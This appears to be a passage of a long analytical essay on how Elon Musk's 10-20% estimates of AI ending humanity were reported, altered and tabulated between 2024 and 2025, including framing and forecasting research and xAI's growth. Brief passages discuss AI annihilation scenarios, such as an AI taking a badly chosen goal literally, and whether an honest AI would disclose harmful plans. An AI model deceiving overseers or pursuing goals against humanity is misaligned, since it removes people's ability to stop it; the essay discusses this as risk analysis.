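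How much weight Musk's deference deserves depends on what Hinton knows. A patient who repeats her oncologist's odds is relying on records of thousands of earlier patients, whereas Hinton called his own range a "wild guess" in the 2025 interview. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post, asks how far people should trust the field's founders over other kinds of experts on AI risk. Its author had watched a skeptical friend change his mind because of what Hinton said. Knowing how to make a neural network learn is relevant to whether a much more capable one would be safe, but any forecast of extinction also depends on how governments and companies would respond to the danger, which that knowledge doesn't settle.

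An outsider also has to choose which expert to defer to. People commonly call Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun the godfathers of AI, but in March 2024 Bengio's estimate was about 20 percent and LeCun's was less than 0.01 percent. Musk presumably picked Hinton partly because Hinton's view was close to what he already believed. If he had wanted the opinion of the field, he could have cited the AI Impacts survey, which was out by that January and had a median estimate of 5 percent.

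## How the March 2024 remark was reported as a risk assessment

Most outlets took Musk's remark from Business Insider, which reported it at the end of March 2024, about twelve days after he spoke to Diamandis. The headline, preserved in a footnote to Wikipedia's *P(doom)*, included the phrases "could be a 20% chance AI destroys humanity" and "but we should do it anyway". It left out Musk's 10 percent and Hinton's name, and it turned his view that the positive scenario outweighs the negative one into a recommendation. The article itself evidently had the full sentence, because several outlets that credit Business Insider quote it, including "probably" and the mention of Hinton.

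### Roman Yampolskiy's reply

Business Insider also asked for a response from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who directs the Cyber Security Laboratory at the University of Louisville. According to TechRadar, he thought Musk's figure "a bit too conservative" and put his own at 99.999999 percent. He had already posted that estimate on X on March 12, a week before the summit, with a link to PauseAI's list of p(doom) values. The News International's *Elon Musk issues fresh AI warning* (2024) quotes him only as saying that the true figure is "much higher in my opinion".

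Unlike Musk, Yampolskiy gave a reason. He thinks controlling a superintelligence is close to impossible, so nobody should build one. He also rejected the argument that a careful company should build one before a careless company does, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would be "equally bad, no matter who makes it". That's right if control is impossible. But someone who gives humanity an 80 or 90 percent chance presumably thinks control is possible, and may reasonably think it depends on who builds the machine. The two men therefore disagree about whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

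By Bayes' rule, moving from Musk's upper estimate of 20 percent to Yampolskiy's 99.999999 percent would require evidence about 400 million times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. It's hard to imagine evidence that strong about a machine nobody has built. TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* reasonably guesses that Yampolskiy wanted to raise serious concerns more than to predict certain doom. TweakTown also says his "doom" includes an AI that enslaves us, whereas Musk had talked only about the end of humanity.

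It was good journalism to ask a specialist to respond, and Yampolskiy's objections helped readers, but putting the two percentages side by side made it look as if two experts had studied the same question and reached different answers. In TechRadar's headline, a top researcher says that AI will end humanity, "but don't worry, Elon Musk disagrees". In the headline of Windows Central's *AI safety researcher warns there's a 99.999999% probability AI will end humanity*, Musk "dwindles it down to 20%", as though he had started from Yampolskiy's number. Musk wasn't answering Yampolskiy, and the only expert he mentioned was Hinton.

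Pairing Musk with Yampolskiy also made Musk look like the optimist. Windows Central's later story *Will AI end humanity?* calls him "seemingly optimistic" for giving a one in five chance that everybody dies. By then Yampolskiy's figure was 99.9 percent, which implies a chance of survival 100,000 times as large as his earlier figure did. If Business Insider had contacted Yann LeCun instead, Musk's estimate would have been at least a thousand times the expert's, and the headlines would presumably have presented Musk as the alarmist.

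### The caveat that Musk gave no reasons

Writers seldom make the same mistake independently, so shared errors in news stories suggest a common source. Kashmir Reader's *Elon Musk says there could be around 20 pc chances of AI*, The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity* and Pinkvilla's *Elon Musk talks about risks of artificial intelligence* all place the summit in Silicon Valley, although it was in Los Angeles. TechRadar's April 7 story says the summit took place "earlier this month", which was true only in March. All four stories name Business Insider and were apparently based on an existing report, so the articles about the remark can't each be counted as an independent account of it.

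Many of these articles noted below their headlines that Musk gave no details of how he had arrived at his conclusion, the most important caveat. The News International, Windows Central and IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care* all reported this, and TweakTown called his estimate "something akin to wild guesswork".

Some outlets noted that Musk had not explained his estimate, but their wording suggested that he had a method. Kashmir Reader wrote that he did not go into the specifics of his "risk calculations", and The Hans India that he did not elaborate on "the methodology behind his risk assessment". This caveat was also a little unfair to Musk, because he had said where the number came from. Both outlets go on to quote him agreeing with Hinton.

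### What the retellings changed

Other writers altered the remark itself. The biggest changes are in VCPost's *Elon Musk Claims AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024), *Can AI end humanity?* (2024) from the Indian stockbroker Upstox, and Khardia's *Elon Musk Continues AI Ambitions Despite Acknowledging 20% Risk to Humanity* on the cryptocurrency site CoinGape.

| Musk's words | Altered version | Outlet or writer | Effect |
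|---|---|---|---|
| "about 10% or 20%" | "1-in-5" | The News International | The lower number disappears |
| "10% or 20%" | "10% to 20%", given as a quotation | Khardia | Two guesses become a range |
| "I probably agree with Geoff Hinton" | An ellipsis | Upstox | A borrowed estimate becomes Musk's own |
| "I probably agree with Geoff Hinton" | Hinton "agreed with the billionaire" | VCPost | The two men change places |
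| "some chance" | "small probability" | The Hans India | A reporter's adjective becomes Musk's belief |
| "end humanity" | "harmful to humans" | Pinkvilla | The outcome becomes far milder |

VCPost made the worst of these errors by swapping Musk and Hinton. It also credits Hinton with Musk's next sentence, that the positive scenario outweighs the negative one. Its readers would conclude that Hinton, the most famous scientist to have left Google to warn about AI, had checked Musk's estimate and thought the risk worth taking, when in fact the estimate had no independent confirmation.

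The same article mishandles a second statistic. Under a subheading stating that CEOs claim AI could destroy humanity in ten years, VCPost reports a 2023 survey in which 42 percent of business leaders thought this could happen and 58 percent did not. The subheading presents the minority's view as that of CEOs in general. Readers could also easily misremember the 42 percent, which is the share of leaders who held that view, as a probability of catastrophe.

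The shorter versions of the range differ in meaning. "One in five" omits the lower end. "Up to 20%", which Upstox used, keeps the upper limit but would also be true of somebody who thought the risk was 1 percent. "Around 20", from Kashmir Reader's headline, treats the upper limit as the midpoint and would allow 25. The wording still varied in September 2026, when one Axios article put Musk "around 20%" and another said "as high as 20%". Both gave Hinton's full range, so Musk appears the more worried of the two.

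Almost everyone changes Musk's "10 or 20 percent" to "10 to 20 percent", including outlets that quote him correctly a paragraph later. The change is small, but it makes the estimate resemble a result with error bars, which Musk's own wording did not. The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us* quotes Musk himself saying "10 to 20 percent" that October. He may have picked up the phrase from his own press coverage, or he may just have found it easier to say.

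Two of the articles contain quotations that their supposed speakers probably never said. Khardia quotes Musk as saying that AI is worth the risk even with "a 1-in-5 chance" of it turning against people. Other outlets that credit Business Insider use the one-in-five phrasing without quoting him, so it was presumably a journalist's paraphrase. IBTimes UK quotes Yampolskiy as saying that the probability is "significantly higher", while The News International quotes him as saying "much higher". The meaning is the same, but the first version can't be verbatim if the second is. IBTimes UK's headline is worse, because it states Yampolskiy's opinion as a fact about AI and says that Musk "Doesn't Care", although Musk spent part of the interview discussing how to make AI safe.

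Pinkvilla reported the estimate as the chance of a milder outcome, that AI "would be harmful to humans". This makes the estimate absurd, because AI already harms some people and the chance is therefore 100 percent. The News International changed the meaning more subtly by reporting a one in five chance that AI would "prove to be an existential threat", since a threat doesn't always come true. If AI has a 20 percent chance of becoming such a threat, and the threat has even odds of ending humanity, the chance that AI ends humanity is 10 percent, half the headline number.

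### A recalculation with nothing to recalculate

VCPost wrote that Musk had "re-calculated his recent AI risk assessment", and Upstox wrote that he had "reassessed his cost-benefit calculation". The phrases are so similar that both probably come from Business Insider's wording. Either would suggest to a reader that Musk had revised an earlier calculation because of new information. But he is not known to have given any percentage for the end of humanity before March 2024, and he didn't give one when CNBC's David Faber asked him for it in 2023.

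Upstox said the new figure was in "significant contrast" to Musk's statement in London the previous November that the probability of AI going bad was "not 0%". The two statements don't conflict, because 20 percent is also above zero. Upstox adds that in November he had refrained from linking AI to the end of humanity. That may be true of the one remark, but he had told Faber that May that AI might destroy humanity, and reporters that September that the chance of it killing everyone was low but above zero.

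Upstox presented Musk as more worried than before, while Windows Central presented him as lowering an estimate of the risk. Both compared his remark with a number or phrase that he wasn't responding to.

### Hedges in science news

Studies disagree about whether journalists make scientific findings sound more certain. Older studies concluded that they do, by removing hedges. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) compared findings in papers with the same findings in the news and found the opposite. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) compared 1.1 million matched pairs and found that the effect depends on where in a paper the finding appears. Journalists tended to play down findings from abstracts but overstate those from limitations sections.

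Musk's sentence is hedged more like a paper's limitations section than its abstract. It contains "I think", "some chance", "probably", "about" and "or something like that", and it gives two numbers instead of one. If reporters are most likely to overstate the most cautious claims, they were likely to overstate this one. The comparison with the two studies is loose, though, because both used findings from scientific papers rather than guesses by famous people.

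A third study, *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024), used crowdworkers to compare 800 findings with versions of them in news stories and tweets for differences in causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. Upstox's ellipsis changes the certainty by removing a "probably", and IBTimes UK's headline is sensationalism. VCPost's swap of Musk and Hinton doesn't fit any of the four categories, because they cover the content of a finding and VCPost changed the speaker.

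A scientific paper also stays available, so a careful reader can check a headline against it. For the March remark, most readers had only a quotation of about 25 words, which outlets cut in different places. Windows Central, IBTimes UK and TweakTown never mention Hinton, so someone who read only those could not tell that Musk was repeating somebody else's figure.

The remark was still news, whatever the basis for the number, because the founder of an AI company was saying that the technology has a 10 or 20 percent chance of ending humanity. Reporting it also fit a long-standing habit of relying on industry sources in AI coverage. A 2018 study of British media by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues, described in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found that 33 percent of the distinct sources in articles about AI came from industry, almost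 twice the share from academia. The Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* adds that 12 percent of the articles, from eight months of reporting in six outlets, mentioned Musk, who founded xAI five years later.

Reporting the remark as a risk assessment mistakes a newsworthy person for an authority on AI. The Spectator's article on Musk's later remarks calls him "our species' leading AI pioneer", a description that fits Hinton much better.

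### Musk's entry in lists of p(doom) values

The figure has lasted in reference lists, where people see it without Musk's full sentence. Wikipedia's table gave his estimate as "10–20%" in early 2025. By August 2025 the table gave "c. 10–30%", with the same footnote to Business Insider's story, and a later version kept that range. The story's headline gives 20 percent, and none of the outlets that retold the story mentions 30 percent. An editor may have had another remark in mind.

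The entry has since gone back to "c. 10–20%". The table now has a date column, which is filled in for about three quarters of its 39 rows but not for Musk's. His row also has no note on what the number covers, while the note in Evan Hubinger's row specifies human extinction within a decade.

Lists of estimates and news stories also cite one another. Wikipedia's source for LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent is TechRadar's article about Musk and Yampolskiy. That article refers readers to a list for other people's estimates, and its comparison of LeCun's estimate with the risk from an asteroid also appears beside his name on PauseAI's list. LeCun's figure quite possibly passed from one list to another through the TechRadar article.

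PauseAI warns that its entries use different definitions and often have no time horizon. It ranks them from highest to lowest, with everyday dangers included for comparison, and Musk comes just below Lina Khan and a single pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. Hinton is well above him, with a note that he recently said "Kinda 50-50". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that the journalist Jon Erlichman asked Hinton whether he was as optimistic about finding a good way forward as he was concerned, and that Hinton replied he was "kind of 50-50 on that". He could have meant even odds of disaster, or only that he was equally hopeful and worried, but the paper lists him at 50 percent for human extinction.

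*The three main doctrines* takes its figures from Wikipedia's list and describes them as estimates that "experts assign" to extinction from losing control of superintelligence. That description doesn't fit Musk, who is not an AI safety researcher and did not say how humanity would end. Wikipedia's list includes a warning that the predictions cover different outcomes, but the paper's summary omits it.

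*The Economics of p(doom)* goes a step further and supplies the reasoning that Musk left out. Its table of illustrative scenarios has a row for him called "Grok Will Know Better", where the model's four component probabilities are 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. They combine as

1 × 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.152,

or about 15 percent, the middle of his range. But 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 also give 15 percent, and somebody who believed those would have a very different picture of the danger. The paper calls its scenarios stylized, but a hurried reader could still come away thinking that Musk had a model. The same table puts Hinton at 50 percent, so Musk and the man he said he agreed with now have separate rows, with different numbers and different invented reasons.

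AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, last edited in December 2023, gives the date and source of each estimate, describes exactly what the person was estimating, and notes whether it is their latest. One entry, from Adam Gleave, is 10 to 20 percent, the same range as Musk's. Gleave was estimating the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm if safety efforts go as well as possible. Without any safety efforts, he put it at 60 to 70 percent. In a table with only names and numbers, he and Musk would appear to agree.

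An entry for Musk in that format would be one line, recording that in March 2024 he put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 or 20 percent, citing Geoffrey Hinton and giving no time frame.

Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a tracker with entries as recent as 2026, removes any figure that its makers can't trace to the person's own words. It puts people who never gave a number in a separate band, with a quotation. Musk would have belonged in that band in 2023. The tracker also uses different marker shapes for different questions, such as whether AI will kill everyone or whether things will go very badly. Musk's remark to Diamandis was about the first question. Seven months later he gave the same percentages for AI that "goes bad", which would need a different marker.

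## 2024 and 2025: the same odds attached to different outcomes

Between September 2024 and March 2025, Musk gave odds of an AI disaster in at least four interviews. The percentages stayed close to those he gave Diamandis in March 2024, but the outcome varied. It was annihilation on two podcasts, AI that "goes bad" at a conference in Riyadh, and killer robots when a US senator asked him.

### All-In and Riyadh, autumn 2024

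In September 2024, Musk appeared on All-In, a podcast hosted by four technology investors. The date was most likely the 9th or 10th, because Business Insider's *Elon Musk explains his 80/20 prediction for what AI means for humans* (2024), published on September 11, places the appearance earlier that week. Musk gave about an 80 percent chance to a good future with "no shortage of goods and services". The other 20 percent was the risk of "human annihilation". The article quotes only those two words about the risk, leaves out the question that led to them, and mentions that Musk joked about annihilation, so it's hard to tell how he phrased the odds or how seriously he meant them.

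The same article also gives a 20 percent chance to a much milder outcome, a "crisis of meaning" among people whose work robots do faster and better. That is probably a mix-up, because the crisis seems to fall within Musk's 80 percent chance of a good outcome. At the VivaTech conference in Paris that May, he described the search for meaning as a problem of the "benign scenario", in which machines do all the work. Fox Business' *Elon Musk expects AI will replace all human jobs* quotes him as saying that in the negative scenario, "all bets are off". He told the senator the same thing the following March, saying everybody would be rich and the challenge would be fulfillment.

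Seven weeks after All-In, on October 29, Peter Diamandis again interviewed Musk, this time by video link at the Future Investment Initiative, a Saudi investment conference in Riyadh. New Atlas' *Elon Musk: Mars by 2026* (2024) has the fullest quotation and places it about three minutes into the 22-minute conversation. Musk said AI would most likely be great, and then, "There's some chance, which could be 10 to 20%, that it goes bad." He said this chance was "not zero", a phrase he favored in 2023, and that "the cup is 80% full, maybe 90%".

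Diamandis' question doesn't appear in New Atlas, The National's *'There is 20 per cent chance AI goes bad'* (2024), or Fortune, which reported the remark alongside xAI's fundraising. We therefore can't tell whether Diamandis asked about extinction and got a vaguer answer, or asked about AI in general.

"Goes bad" is the vaguest outcome Musk attached to the range in these interviews. It could mean extinction, permanent rule by machines, or a decade of mass unemployment and fraud. He went on to call AI "a significant existential threat", which suggests he had something near extinction in mind. But he then described falling birth rates as the longer-term threat, giving the example of South Korea shrinking to about a third of its present population. That would be a calamity, though more than 15 million people would still live there. If Musk puts both dangers on one list, we can't infer from the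 word "existential" that he meant everyone would die.

The National also reports that Musk "aligned with" Hinton's earlier assessments. None of the three accounts quotes Musk mentioning Hinton, but New Atlas cuts the quotation just after the remark about the cup, so he may have mentioned Hinton in the omitted part.

### Joe Rogan and Ted Cruz, early 2025

Musk appeared on episode 2281 of Joe Rogan's podcast, released on February 28, 2025. He was then running the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, known as DOGE, and he and Rogan talked about government spending for much of the nearly three-hour episode. The odds came up a little after two hours and 18 minutes. According to Sportskeeda's *Executes you if you misgender someone*, Rogan had asked whether AI could solve engineering problems such as heat shields, which keep spacecraft from burning up on re-entry, and whether there was "potential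 for a net benefit".

When Joe Rogan asked about the benefits of AI, Musk brought up the risk of annihilation himself. He agreed that there was a potential benefit, put the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent, and added, "Only 20% chance of annihilation." He expected the future with AI to be "either super awesome or super bad". Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)*, an anonymous page that copies his lines from a published transcript, also quotes him ruling out "something in the middle".

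This is the only one of the four interviews in which he is on record explaining how the bad outcome might come about. He said that if developers taught an AI that misgendering somebody was the worst thing that could happen, it might annihilate all humans to make sure nobody was ever misgendered again. He had told Rogan a similar story in October 2023, with environmentalism as the dangerous value.

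The serious idea behind the story is that a system that pursues a badly chosen goal literally enough can do terrible things its designers never asked for. Researchers worried about this long before Musk did. But a listener could accept the whole story and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand, because the story describes how a catastrophe could happen without showing how likely it is. To get to 20 percent, Musk would have to estimate how likely developers are to give a powerful AI such a goal, how likely the AI is to take it that literally, and how likely people are to fail to stop it.

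Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, conducted the last of the four interviews for his podcast *Verdict*. He and his co-host, Ben Ferguson, recorded it at the White House, and it came out on March 17, 2025. Cruz asked Musk whether Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, was real, and how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity".

Musk's answer was very short, and the published versions of it disagree:

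- Singju Post, a website that publishes transcripts, has "Likely, maybe 10%", and then, when Cruz asks for a time frame, "Actually 10 years".
- CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, has "Maybe 10% or 20% likely, on a 5-to-10-year timeframe".
- Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on 'The View' and Said Elon Musk Told Him*, which is mainly about Cruz's retelling in 2026, has "20% likely. Maybe 10%" and a timeline of five to ten years.

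Singju Post's version makes little sense, because nobody calls a 10 percent chance likely. If Musk said "20% likely, maybe 10%" and the transcriber missed the first number, the result would be what Singju Post printed. Musk's next answer supports this, since he told Cruz that the glass was "80 to 90% full", which leaves 10 to 20 percent empty. "Actually 10 years" is probably also a mishearing of "five to 10 years". Transcribers make such mistakes with Musk, who often mumbles. Fortune's report from Riyadh quotes him as saying "this sub chance" where the other outlets heard "some chance". CryptoRank's version gets the numbers right but runs two answers together, so readers can't see that Musk gave the time frame only because Cruz asked for it.

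Cruz was surprised by the answer ("So soon?") and asked whether Musk really saw a world where that was possible. Musk said yes, but put the likelihood of "extreme prosperity for all" at 80 percent. Cruz then said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese, and the conversation moved on to chip factories and soon to *Star Wars*. Cruz got more out of Musk than the other interviewers seem to have done, because he named an outcome and asked for a date, but he didn't ask why Musk chose 20 percent.

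### The four statements together

| Interview | Figure | Outcome | Time horizon | Hedge | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-In, about September 9 or 10, 2024 | 20 percent | "human annihilation" | None | "about", in Business Insider's paraphrase | None reported |
| Riyadh, October 29, 2024 | 10 to 20 percent | AI "goes bad" | None | "some chance", "could be", "maybe" | None reported |
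| Joe Rogan, February 28, 2025 | 20 percent | "annihilation" | None | "I think" | An AI might take a badly chosen goal literally |
| Ted Cruz, March 17, 2025 | 20 percent, maybe 10 | "killer robots annihilating humanity" (Cruz's words) | Five to ten years | "maybe" | None |

Musk gave a time horizon for catastrophe only in his answer to Cruz. In Riyadh he expected AI to match all humans combined in 2028 or 2029, and four months later he told Rogan 2029 or 2030, but on neither occasion did he say how soon after that a catastrophe might happen.

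The "five to ten years" Musk gave Cruz could mean a window from March 2030 to March 2035, or loosely, within ten years. Under both readings, robots will either have annihilated humanity by the spring of 2035 or not, which makes this the most testable of the four statements. Cruz may have influenced the time frame, since he had asked a few minutes earlier what life with AI would be like in ten years.

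The outcome also depended on who named it. Musk chose the phrase "goes bad" himself and brought up annihilation unprompted on Rogan's podcast, but Cruz introduced the killer robots. If Cruz had asked about an engineered plague instead, Musk would probably still have said 20 percent, maybe 10.

### No room for a lesser disaster

Annihilation is one of the ways in which AI could go bad. The chance of going bad therefore has two parts:

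P(goes bad) = P(annihilation) + P(goes bad, but people survive).

If the total chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 percent and the chance of annihilation is also 20 percent, there would be no chance of a catastrophe short of annihilation, such as an AI dictatorship or a war started by AI that a billion people survive.

The outcome Cruz described is narrower still, because it specifies both the weapon (robots) and the period (ten years). If that outcome has a 20 percent chance, and the chance of AI annihilating humanity by any means at any time is also 20 percent, then there is no chance that AI will kill everyone with a virus, or in 2040. Hardly anybody believes that, and there's no sign that Musk does.

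Suppose a woman gives AI a 20 percent chance of going bad. She thinks people survive in half of the bad cases, perhaps as subjects of the machines, so her chance of annihilation is 10 percent. She thinks half of the annihilations would come after 2035, which leaves 5 percent for the earlier ones. She thinks robots would do the killing in two out of five of those, and engineered diseases or other methods in the rest, so her answer to Cruz's question should be 2 percent. Her beliefs are consistent, but she would answer 20, 10 or 2 percent depending on whether an interviewer asked about AI going bad, about annihilation, or Cruz's question.

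Musk told Rogan that the chance of annihilation was 20 percent, the top of his range, and gave the remaining 80 percent to the good outcome. Business Insider reports the same split from All-In. That split leaves no probability for lesser disasters. His range could account for them if he put the chance of AI going bad at 20 percent and the chance of annihilation at 10 percent.

A better defense is the one he gave Rogan, that the future will be either super awesome or super bad, with nothing in between. If that's right, nearly every bad outcome is annihilation, and the two probabilities should be almost equal. The view has some basis, since a superintelligence that wanted us dead could presumably kill us all, and one that wanted to help us could make us very rich. But in the same interview Musk described an outcome in between, an omnipotent "woke nanny AI" that executes people for misgendering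 someone. He called this miserable and said it was possible. Most people would presumably survive it by being careful about what they said. In May 2023 he had also imagined an AI "uber-nanny" that takes control to keep us safe. His estimates of 80 and 20 percent leave no probability for either of these outcomes, though both should have some.

The good side has the same problem. The outcome Musk puts at 80 percent is more than survival. On All-In it was a future in which "everyone can have everything they want", and with Cruz it was extreme prosperity for all. His estimates assign no probability to a world in which AI turns out to be roughly as important as electricity, with large benefits and some nasty side effects.

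People don't keep their probabilities exactly consistent on podcasts, so the four statements are best read as one rough opinion, that there's something like a one in five chance of a disaster on the largest scale. Read that way, the specific outcomes in the headlines don't add information. Someone who read that Musk sees a 20 percent chance of killer robots would be wrong to conclude that he had thought about robots in particular.

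Like Musk, people are generally bad at lowering a probability when the event becomes more specific. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 115 people at a 1982 forecasting congress for estimates about the next year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations, which can't be more likely. The typical answer was 0.14 percent for the break alone and 0.47 percent for the break with the invasion. The invasion gave people a story that felt plausible, and "killer robots" may do the same for annihilation.

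Changing the time horizon can also have little effect on people's estimates. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) describes people estimating whether Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall. Ordinary forecasters gave it a 40 percent chance of falling within three months and a 41 percent chance within six. The best forecasters in the tournament said 15 and 24 percent. Musk resembled the ordinary forecasters in this respect, giving the same odds with Cruz's ten-year limit as he had with no limit.

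### The effect of putting the good odds first

In Riyadh, Musk first said that AI was most likely to be great, then that it might go bad. On Rogan's podcast, he gave the 80 percent chance of a good outcome first, then described the chance of a bad one as "only" 20 percent. When Cruz asked about the bad odds, Musk gave those first, but as soon as Cruz sounded alarmed, he said the glass was 80 to 90 percent full.

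An 80 percent chance of a good outcome and a 20 percent chance of annihilation are the same belief if nothing else can happen, but people react to them differently. In the classic demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), students imagined a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. The certain program was chosen by 72 percent. Another group of 155 read about the same two programs in terms of deaths. Under the certain program 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain program, even though saving 200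 of the 600 people means that 400 die.

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people in all, and found the effect again at roughly half its original size.

A medical experiment from the following year is closer to what Musk does, because it tested how the wording of a risk of death affects people's choices. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave a better chance of being alive after five years, but 10 in 100 patients died during the operation or soon afterwards, while none died during radiation. Of the participants who read how many patients survived, such as 90 in 100 for surgery, 18 percent preferred radiation, compared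 with 44 percent of those who read how many died. The wording affected doctors about as much as patients.

If this carries over, people who hear "80 percent likely to be great" will be more comfortable with building superintelligence than people who hear "a one in five chance that everyone dies". Rogan later retold Musk's odds as a game of Russian roulette, which people usually describe by the risk of death even though the player will probably survive. The comparison is fair, since one bullet in a six-chamber revolver kills the player 16.7 percent of the time, which is within Musk's range, and with five chambers the risk is exactly 20 percent.

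The experiments don't fit Musk's case perfectly. Their participants saw only one side of the odds and had to make a choice, while Musk usually gives both sides and doesn't ask his listeners to choose anything. Hearing both sides probably weakens the effect. Neither order of presenting them is neutral, and a speaker who thinks the good outcome is four times as likely has an honest reason to mention it first. The press tends to frame the odds the other way. The National's headline kept the 20 percent but dropped the 10 and "most likely going to be great".

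The word "only" is harder to defend. It implies that the listener expected a number higher than 20 percent, but Rogan had asked about heat shields and wasn't expecting one. Musk may have meant it as a dry joke. It would be a good one, because it relies on everyone knowing that 20 percent is dreadful.

The glass is misleading in a subtler way, because it turns a probability into an amount. A glass that is 80 percent full still holds most of a drink, but an 80 percent chance of abundance leaves everyone with either all of it or, if Musk's other outcome is annihilation, nothing. Musk explained to Cruz that he meant a likelihood, but judging by New Atlas' quotation, he didn't explain this in Riyadh.

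### An earlier 80 and 20, and a quotation to avoid

Musk may have used this split before he cited Hinton for it. Business Insider's *Elon Musk says there's a 'not zero' chance of AI* (2023), on his conversation with Rishi Sunak that November, reports that he thinks AI is likely to be "80% good and 20% bad". If he gave those numbers in London, he had his own figure four months before he said "I probably agree with Geoff Hinton" at the Abundance Summit, and he borrowed less from Hinton than that remark suggests.

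The evidence for that is thin. Business Insider gives the split in its own words, and the only odds it quotes from Musk are the familiar "not zero percent". The split is also ambiguous in the same way as the glass. "80 percent good and 20 percent bad" could mean a 20 percent chance of disaster, or effects that are mostly good with some harm.

The four interviews aren't a complete record either. In his Paris remarks of May 2024, as Fox Business quotes them, Musk described a benign and a negative scenario but gave no percentage for either. He discussed AI again that June at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, but it's unclear what odds he gave, if any. In June 2025 he spoke to young founders at an event held by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, where he appears to have repeated the 10 to 20 percent range, again in agreement with Hinton.

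Reporters who cover Musk's odds quote what he said aloud, and their coverage has turned up no post on X, the social network he owns, in which he states or endorses a percentage. Such a post would at least settle his exact wording, because it would not rely on a transcript. The closest is a May 2024 reply to an article about Hinton's warnings. Fortune mentions the reply but reports no figure in it.

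One easily repeated quotation is best not relied on. Founderboat's *I think there's about a 20% chance that AI leads to human* quotes Musk as telling Rogan on October 30, 2025 that there is "about a 20% chance that AI leads to human extinction". If genuine, it would be his clearest statement on the subject, because it gives a single number for a specific outcome. Musk did appear on Rogan's podcast at about that time, and 20% is his usual number.

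But the page offers no timestamp or transcript, and the Musk it quotes doesn't sound like he does in other interviews. He speaks in finished paragraphs, warns against seeming "alarmist", and lists the drawbacks of flying cars, which he calls "a terrible idea". According to news coverage, Musk hinted in the real episode that Tesla was about to unveil a car that might fly. If the page is wrong about something reporters noticed at once, there's no reason to trust it on a sentence that none of them seems to have picked up. Anyone who wants to quote Musk on annihilation can use his February 2025 answer to Rogan, which has a timestamp.

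## Building xAI while giving these odds

Musk was running xAI, a company that builds AI, every time he put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. He had founded it a year before the Abundance Summit. His estimate hardly changed over the following two years, while the company's spending multiplied.

### From the pause letter to the stock market

In March 2023, Musk incorporated xAI and signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He probably incorporated the company first, because news reports dated the Nevada filing to March 9 and the letter came out on March 22, though Robertson (2026), who covered Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI live, says he signed shortly before incorporating. He launched xAI publicly that July, within the six months he had asked others to pause for. That didn't break the letter's terms, which covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4,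 and xAI had no such system yet.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, documents xAI's later growth.

| Year | Capital spending on AI | Odds of disaster Musk gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.46 billion | "not zero" |
| 2024 | $5.6 billion | 10 or 20 percent in March, 20 in September, 10 to 20 in October |
| 2025 | $12.7 billion | 20 percent in February, "20, maybe 10" in March, apparently 10 to 20 in June |

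The spending is by SpaceX's current AI segment, which includes the social network X as well as Grok. Its spending rose about 27-fold in two years. The segment spent another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly three quarters of SpaceX's total capital spending.

Investors kept supplying money while Musk gave these odds. xAI raised $6 billion in 2024 at a valuation of $24 billion. The day after Musk told the Riyadh conference that AI might go bad, Fortune pointed out that the company was reportedly in talks at a valuation of about $40 billion. xAI acquired X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. SpaceX then listed its shares on June 12 and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). It had told buyers that it wanted the money partly to expand its AI computing.

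### Would a truth-seeking AI be safer?

Musk's first argument for xAI was that an AI devoted to the truth would be less dangerous. He told Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that an AI that wants to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because we are an interesting part of it. SpaceX defines truth seeking in its prospectus as the "active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality". The prospectus summary presents truth seeking as good for science and business, without linking it to safety.

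Musk's argument that a curious AI would preserve humanity because people are interesting only works if the AI also cares whether human lives go well. Biologists find fruit flies fascinating, but they still breed them, dissect them and throw them away. An AI might satisfy its curiosity about people with a few thousand people, or with recordings.

Honesty would help in a different way, because if an AI answers truthfully when people ask what it is planning, they have a chance to stop it. Training a model not to deceive could lower the risk, but that is a reason for a separate company only if xAI does this training better than its rivals.

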